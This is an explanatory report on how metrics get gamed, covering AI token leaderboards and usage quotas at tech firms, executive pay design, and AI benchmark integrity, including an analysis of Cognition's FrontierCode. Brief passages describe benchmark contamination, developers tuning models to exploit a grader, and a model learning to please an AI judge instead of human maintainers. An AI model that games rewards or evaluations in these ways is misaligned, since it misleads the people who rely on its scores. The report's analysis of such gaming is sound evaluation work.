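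Amazon had a similar ranking, KiroRank. In May, the Financial Times reported that employees were giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) attributes part of this to employees who were describing their colleagues, while Tom's Hardware's *big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit* reports that some employees admitted doing it themselves. Amazon closed the ranking on May 29, according to the Miami Herald. Heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the ranking had begun with good intentions but that inflated use had cost the company money. Treadwell's admission is better evidence than anonymous complaints, although he is not reported to have given a figure.

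A fairly new engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they inflated their token use because they worried about job security and did not want to appear to use too little AI, not because they wanted to top the ranking. They asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features they planned to discard, and gave it work they could have done faster by hand. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding tools and let them look up one another's spending. Some engineers aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even if nobody finds a new use for AI.

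### What employees believed about their reviews

Amazon said token use would not count in performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers watched the figures anyway, and that one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Both accounts may be accurate, because a manager who has seen the ranking can form an opinion of someone without entering a number in a review, and employees respond to what they think managers notice. Similarly, teachers who hope for promotion have a reason to chase test scores even when no bonus is offered.

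Meta's position is harder to reconcile with its own documents. In 2025 it told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026. Long Yue (2026), in *Meta Announces Changes to AI Performance Standards*, a Chinese report based on The Information's coverage, says token use was one of hundreds of figures in Meta's performance-management system. In April, Bosworth warned in an internal memo that token use did not measure impact. In September, Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI-adoption dashboards to evaluate them.

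A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said that the label "AI Native" had never played a part in reviews. Some employees disagreed, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. The article also reports that the new review guidelines removed "usage of AI" as a criterion. If AI usage was in the old guidelines, employees had good reason to think it mattered, whether or not token counts ever changed anyone's rating.

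Amazon's guidance for engineers, revised in October, says that more AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. But the company still wants to measure AI use, as the title of Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) indicates. Other employers are only now adding AI to employee reviews. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, according to Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*.

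### How much of the counted use was padding?

The stories from Meta, Amazon and Microsoft show that some people inflated their use, but not how many. The best measurement comes from a Chinese medical-device company that counted queries instead of tokens. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's AI assistant. From April 2025, the company required each of them to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who fell short once and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

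Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the employee had already sent that month, or had nothing to do with work. By this definition, which misses pointless but new questions about work, 31% of queries sent under the quota were low quality. Employees also rushed to meet the quota, sending more than twice as many queries a day at the end of the month as in the first half.

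Headquarters halved the quota in July after complaints that it took too much time. The table compares employees who used the assistant under each quota.

| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded it by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Headquarters halved the AI-use quota in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others ignored. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched immediately, and 15 still enforced the old quota in December. The researchers could therefore compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The fall in genuine queries was too small to distinguish from zero.

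The researchers could observe individual output only for sales staff, who sold 7% more after their branch switched. They may have spent less time filling the quota, or used the assistant for better purposes. The sales data cover only eight branches, but the estimate changed little when the researchers left out any one of them.

Token use is a weak guide to output, even without padding. JetBrains set no target for token use, so its engineers had little reason to inflate it. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 of them for five weeks and counted their commits, the sets of code changes that programmers save to a project. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used at least 39 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th).

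Some of those tokens went to useful work that commits don't record. In 89% of their responses, technical staff who had used the coding agents reported using them for something besides coding, such as research or planning. A token count doesn't show whether tokens went to such work or were wasted. Uber, for example, used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, treats this as a consequence of the fashion for high token use, but enthusiastic, sensible use could have produced the same bill.

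### Did the push to use AI work?

The main defence of these counts is that people need a push to try something new. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's ranking sounded unhealthy but told Fortune that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. An employer might accept some inflated usage for a few months if employees learned to use a valuable tool.

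The Chinese quota got people to try the assistant. The share of employees who had used it rose from 14.8% at the end of March 2025, its first month, to 59.1% at the end of June. But every branch got the quota at the same time, so Gong and colleagues could not tell how many employees would have tried the assistant anyway, or whether the original quota of 100 queries raised or lowered sales compared with having none. Their sales result does show that 200 queries was too many for the sales staff.

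Shopify, an e-commerce company, began ranking staff by their AI token use in 2025, and Gergely considers the ranking a success. Managers asked the heaviest users what they were building, which would have exposed pointless use. The company later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. This account comes largely from Shopify's head of engineering and includes no comparison with similar developers who had no ranking.

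A stronger study concerns a target for output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the company nearly reached this target in the tenth month. The number of merged pull requests barely changed when the target was new, but rose as individual developers began using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

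He et al. estimate that AI use accounted for an increase of about 46% per developer by April 2026, although two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. Developers did not seem to be gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The target may have helped by persuading people to start, since most began using the coding agent Claude Code soon after the announcement. But the company introduced Claude Code at about the same time, and developers might have started using it without a target.

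The count of pull requests also didn't measure how much human review they received. The number per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality didn't obviously fall, but problems such as hard-to-maintain code could take longer to appear.

### The share of code written by AI

Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. The engineer who spoke to Gergely said Microsoft tracks this figure internally. An engineer can raise it as easily as a token count, by giving an agent a change that would be quicker to make by hand.

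When AI writes a high share of a company's code, total output may have risen a lot, stayed the same or fallen. If AI writes a share s of the code, and people write h times as much by hand as they did before AI, total output is h/(1 − s) times the old level. At a 90% share, output is ten times the old level if people write as much by hand as before, and unchanged if they write a tenth as much. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and the total per developer was 2.09 times the earlier level, so developers were producing about a fifth as many pull requests without AI as before. Spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold in nine months.

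Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If both figures are based on the same measure of code, a share of exactly 90% would mean that engineers themselves wrote 4.5 times as much code as they had contributed in 2024. That is hard to believe, so either Claude's share was probably nearer 98% or the figures are based on different measures.

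The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. It doesn't show that they produce 45 times as much useful software, because the same feature can take 100 lines or 1,000. It also doesn't show how much faster Anthropic develops better models, because that also depends on computing power and choosing the right experiments. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers and was about to sell shares, so it had reason to publish an impressive number.

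Google DeepMind reported the same month that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Meta reports that AI agents assist in 93% of its code changes, but the September memo that disclosed this said adoption was not the goal.

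DeepMind's report shows that AI can write most of a lab's code without the lab's models improving noticeably faster. AI may still have helped. If each advance is harder than the last, progress might have slowed without it, and that would not show up in a steady index. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). To test that claim, DeepMind would need to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI, and the share of code written by AI does not measure that.

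## Which changes keep measured gains close to real ones?

People who set rewards often have no better measure, but they can still change when the reward arrives, who judges the work, and how much the people being judged know in advance. Evidence supports some of these changes, while others are only proposals.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Longer-term pay for executives | A comparison of close shareholder votes |
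| Recovery of pay after misstated results | Early effects of a 2022 American rule |
| Supervisors' judgement alongside a weaker bonus | Theory, with mixed results in practice |
| Keeping the exact measure uncertain | Theory only |
| New or hidden benchmark questions | Tests on AI models |
| Publishing every result | Promising in medicine, only a proposal for AI leaderboards |
| Outside testing under fixed conditions | In use for schools and AI models |
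| An audit trail for every benchmark score | Proposal only |
| Penalties for wrong answers | Tests in training, only a proposal for the main benchmarks |

### Pay that depends on later results

In the simplified version of Stein's model, executives inflate earnings more when they are about to sell a larger fraction of their shares. Suppose a board grants a chief executive the same number of shares every year, and the executive sells each grant when it vests. With three-year vesting, the executive holds three grants at a time and is about to sell a third of the total. With seven-year vesting, the fraction is a seventh, and the model predicts two-thirds less inflation and eight-ninths less damage than with three-year vesting.

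The vesting studies show that the timing of pay affects decisions, but not what happens when a company moves to longer-term pay. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) studied 808 shareholder proposals between 1997 and 2012 that asked American companies to adopt such pay. Companies whose shareholders support these proposals may differ from others in many ways, but whether a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote, as one did at Lucent Technologies in 2005, or 49.9% should depend only on luck.

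Only 65 votes fell within five points of the threshold. Among these, share prices did 1.42% better on the day of the vote when the proposal passed than when it failed, after allowing for wider market movements. An estimate of the jump at the threshold based on all 808 votes was 1.14%.

The companies' later accounts are better evidence than the share price, because longer-term pay is supposed to improve on the share price as a measure. Two to four years after a narrow pass, operating profit was higher by 0.9% of assets. Research spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, and companies obtained more patents. A larger share of those patents was either very widely cited or hardly cited at all, as one would expect if managers were taking more risks on research.

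The profit result only just reaches statistical significance. The votes were advisory, although long-term pay did rise after proposals passed. Flammer and Bansal warn against applying the results to companies without activist shareholders. The proposals covered several kinds of long-term pay, so the results don't show whether a board should choose five years or ten. In September 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that gives shareholders a way to put such proposals to a vote.

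Longer vesting also makes pay riskier. If a share price typically varies by 30% a year, the spread of likely results is about 52% after three years and 79% after seven. In models of performance pay, the extra pay needed to make up for risk grows with the variance, so it is more than twice as high for seven-year vesting as for three-year vesting. A rich chief executive can bear that risk more easily than an engineer whose savings and job depend on the same company. The engineer also has less influence over the share price, so the company gains less from making them wait.

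### Taking back pay after misstated results

In a clawback, a company takes back pay it has already given. In October 2022, the SEC required stock exchanges to make listed companies adopt a written clawback policy, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Clawback Rules* (2022). If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover the part of any executive bonus from the previous three years that exceeded what the correct figures would have earned. For example, an executive paid 1% of profit would return $500,000 if the company lowered its reported profit from $200 million to $150 million. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2025) notes that the rule applies to honest mistakes as well as misconduct.

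Critics expected boards to raise executives' pay to compensate for the new risk. A working paper by Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger found no sign of this, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). The researchers found that companies the rule forced to adopt a policy hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published earnings sooner than companies that already had one.

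More accountants should mean fewer errors, but accounting errors often take years to surface, so it is too early to say whether misreporting has fallen. Recoveries have been rare. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025) reports that 50 companies disclosed in the first half of 2025 that they had checked whether they needed to recover pay, and only six disclosed a recovery. Macy's, the department store chain, recovered $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses. The threat of a clawback may still deter some misreporting, but these counts don't measure that effect.

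A clawback also does nothing about harmful decisions that the company reports accurately, such as cancelling a good research project to raise profit. University of Melbourne's *Incentives and Corporate Decisions* describes research finding that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on accounting choices and more on real business decisions, including cuts to long-term investment. Companies had shifted in the same direction after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A clawback alone could therefore replace misleading numbers with worse decisions, which is a reason to combine it with longer-term pay.

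### More measures, or a supervisor's judgement

An employer might try to correct a bad measure by adding others. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) explains that, under the basic theory, an employer should use any measure that gives information about the employee's effort. But it also cites a 2001 result by Srikant Datar, Susan Kulp and Richard Lambert that ignoring an informative measure can be better when pay rises linearly with each measure. Adding a measure to the pay formula also gives the employee another one to try to raise.

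Baker, Gibbons and Murphy instead combine a formula with a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement. In the earlier example of Baker's model, where gaming raises the measure twice as fast as real work does, the best formula bonus is 0.2 and yields a net value of 0.1. Suppose the firm also promises 0.5 for each unit of real work, which a supervisor can recognise but nobody could prove in court. The best formula bonus then falls to 0.1. The employee does 0.6 units of real work and 0.2 of gaming, and the net value rises to 0.4, out of a possible 0.5.

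This works only if the firm keeps its promise. It could save 0.3 by pretending the work was poor and withholding the judged part of the bonus. But employees would then stop trusting it and respond only to the formula. If the firm had been keeping all the net value, it would lose 0.3 in every later period. A firm that expects to stay in business should therefore pay.

In *Can Principals Identify Effective Teachers?* (2008), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared American head teachers' ratings of their staff with pupils' progress on tests. The heads could generally pick out the best and worst teachers but were much less able to distinguish among those in the middle. A bonus based on a supervisor's judgement might therefore work better for rewarding exceptional work and catching serious neglect than for ranking everybody.

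Relying on judgement can also allow favouritism. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) studied a bank that let supervisors decide how much weight to give various measures of each branch manager's work. Supervisors relied mostly on financial results, changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and ignored some measures that predicted future profit. Branch managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually switched to a formula based only on revenue, which was narrower than the measure it had originally tried to improve. This is a single case.

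### Keeping the measure uncertain

Employees can't concentrate on the measured task if they don't know which task that will be. Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the employer will toss a coin afterwards to decide which task pays $2 an hour and which pays nothing. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either $20 or nothing, while spending five hours on each earns a certain $10. Both choices average $10, so an employee who dislikes risk will split the time evenly.

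Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer developed this idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). They found that uncertainty about the weights balances effort better but exposes the employee to more risk for the same amount of work. This uncertainty is most useful when the employee has only a weak preference between the tasks and the employer badly needs both. An employee who finds one task much easier may still neglect the other.

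This is a mathematical result, and an employer that put it into practice would also need employees' trust. An employer that chose the weights after seeing employees' results could pick those that cost it least or favoured its friends, which a public coin toss would prevent.

Secrecy can also discourage effort. Edward Lazear (2006) showed that pupils who find learning difficult may study very little if any topic might appear in the exam, and that announcing the topics at least gets them to learn those. A predictable test may have similarly encouraged effort in the Indian schools, where teachers had been doing little.

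### New and hidden benchmark questions

A model can't have memorised the answers to questions written after it was trained. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used this to check GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, by writing more than a thousand new problems of similar difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well as before. This audit measure showed which models' scores contamination had inflated.

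Writing new questions is expensive, and lower scores may just mean that the new set is harder. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, reduces the cost by continually collecting problems and recording their dates, so testers can use only problems newer than the model.

The alternative, keeping the questions private, works less well than it seems to because a developer that runs its own model on its own computers receives every question during the test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set because it could read them, but a private benchmark could have just as many without outsiders knowing.

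### Publishing every attempt and testing from outside

The best evidence that disclosure reduces selective reporting comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found that the treatment helped. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed too, but registration prevents researchers from measuring several outcomes and reporting the most flattering one.

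Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently. This would expose the same practice on leaderboards, but it would also reveal developers' unreleased models to their rivals. Developers might then run their early tests privately with paid voters, in which case the leaderboard would omit most of the attempts even if it published every score it had.

Outside testing also addresses the problem of developers choosing their own test conditions. When Anthropic and Meta published very different AutomationBench scores for the same model, a single tester using one set of tools and time limits could have shown how the model compared with its rivals. However, Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that people underestimate how difficult independent evaluation is. One difficulty is that a fixed harness may suit some models better than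 others, but letting each developer supply its own brings back the differences outside testing was meant to remove.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would cover:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the designers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
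- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Companies would have to provide the same information for their internal benchmarks.

SWE-Bench Pro shows why it would help to publish which benchmark tasks are broken. The best model solved about 587 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 219 of the 731 were broken, but Ganhotra notes that it did not publish its verdict on each task. If the model solved every broken task, it solved only 368 of the 512 sound ones, or 72%, but it could have solved all 512. With a list of the broken tasks, anyone who had the model's results could replace this range with a single figure.

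The same list would help developers game the benchmark. If it revealed which function names the tests looked for, a developer could train a model to use them, and the score would rise without the code improving. Benchmark maintainers who regularly replace questions could avoid this by publishing the full trail only for retired questions. Buyers would also have to read the trail, and investors seem to neglect published vesting schedules, which suggests that many buyers would not.

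### Do penalties for wrong answers change behaviour?

Deducting points for wrong answers during training can reduce hallucination. In *TruthRL* (2025), Zhepei Wei and colleagues gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. This reduced hallucination by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A public leaderboard's penalty for wrong answers would improve models only if developers cared enough about the new score to change their training. Nobody has shown that they would, but the penalty could change the rankings. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model leads by two points when only correct answers count, but subtracting one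 point for each wrong answer puts the newer model ahead, −4 to −51.

A large penalty makes a model more cautious, so it also withholds some answers that would have been right. This may explain the newer model's slightly lower accuracy.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, combines hidden questions, several measures and human judgement in its benchmark FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote down what a change would have to do before they would merge it. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks.

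Some of these criteria are blocking, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose the blocking criteria carry 60 points out of 100 and the rest, such as readability, carry 40. A solution that meets all the blocking criteria and earns 20 of the other 40 points scores 80%.

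One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The program's output was correct, but if anyone later changed where the function sent its messages, long warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion. A benchmark that checked only the program's output would have missed the fault.

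Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method but draws tasks from 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as noticing that a reported bug also exists in similar code. The table shows scores for five of the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
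| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

#### What could a developer game?

Cognition has a conflict of interest because it writes the FrontierCode benchmark and sells SWE-2, a model scored on it. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that SWE-2 had come within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A buyer who saw only Cognition's benchmark would have thought the two models were much closer than Terminal-Bench suggests.

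The new version of FrontierCode gives some reassurance. Cognition published the results even though its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth of the eight models. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, so the gap between the two models' scores shows what that training added. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version, 6.2 on the new one and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the training had only taught SWE-2 to exploit the old version, its lead should have shrunk on the other two tests.

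Other developers could still find weaknesses in the grading. An AI judge assesses code quality, and a model trained against a similar judge might learn to write code that scores well instead of code that maintainers like, as happened with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. FrontierCode also checks that any tests the model writes fail on the old code, to confirm that they detect the fault. But a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, even if the test checks nothing useful. Before a task is approved, its author and Devin both try to get bad solutions to pass, which should catch the tricks they think of.

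The published scores are also flattering because Cognition reports each model at its best-scoring effort setting, which may cost more than the setting a customer would use.

The grading may also be too strict in places. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, so a criterion that one maintainer treats as blocking may be a minor preference to another. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

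Cognition could allow an outside check without publishing its tasks. It could ask maintainers who did not write the criteria to review a confidential sample of passing and failing solutions, without telling them which had passed. If they would merge most of the passing solutions and few of the failing ones, the score would measure what Cognition says it measures.
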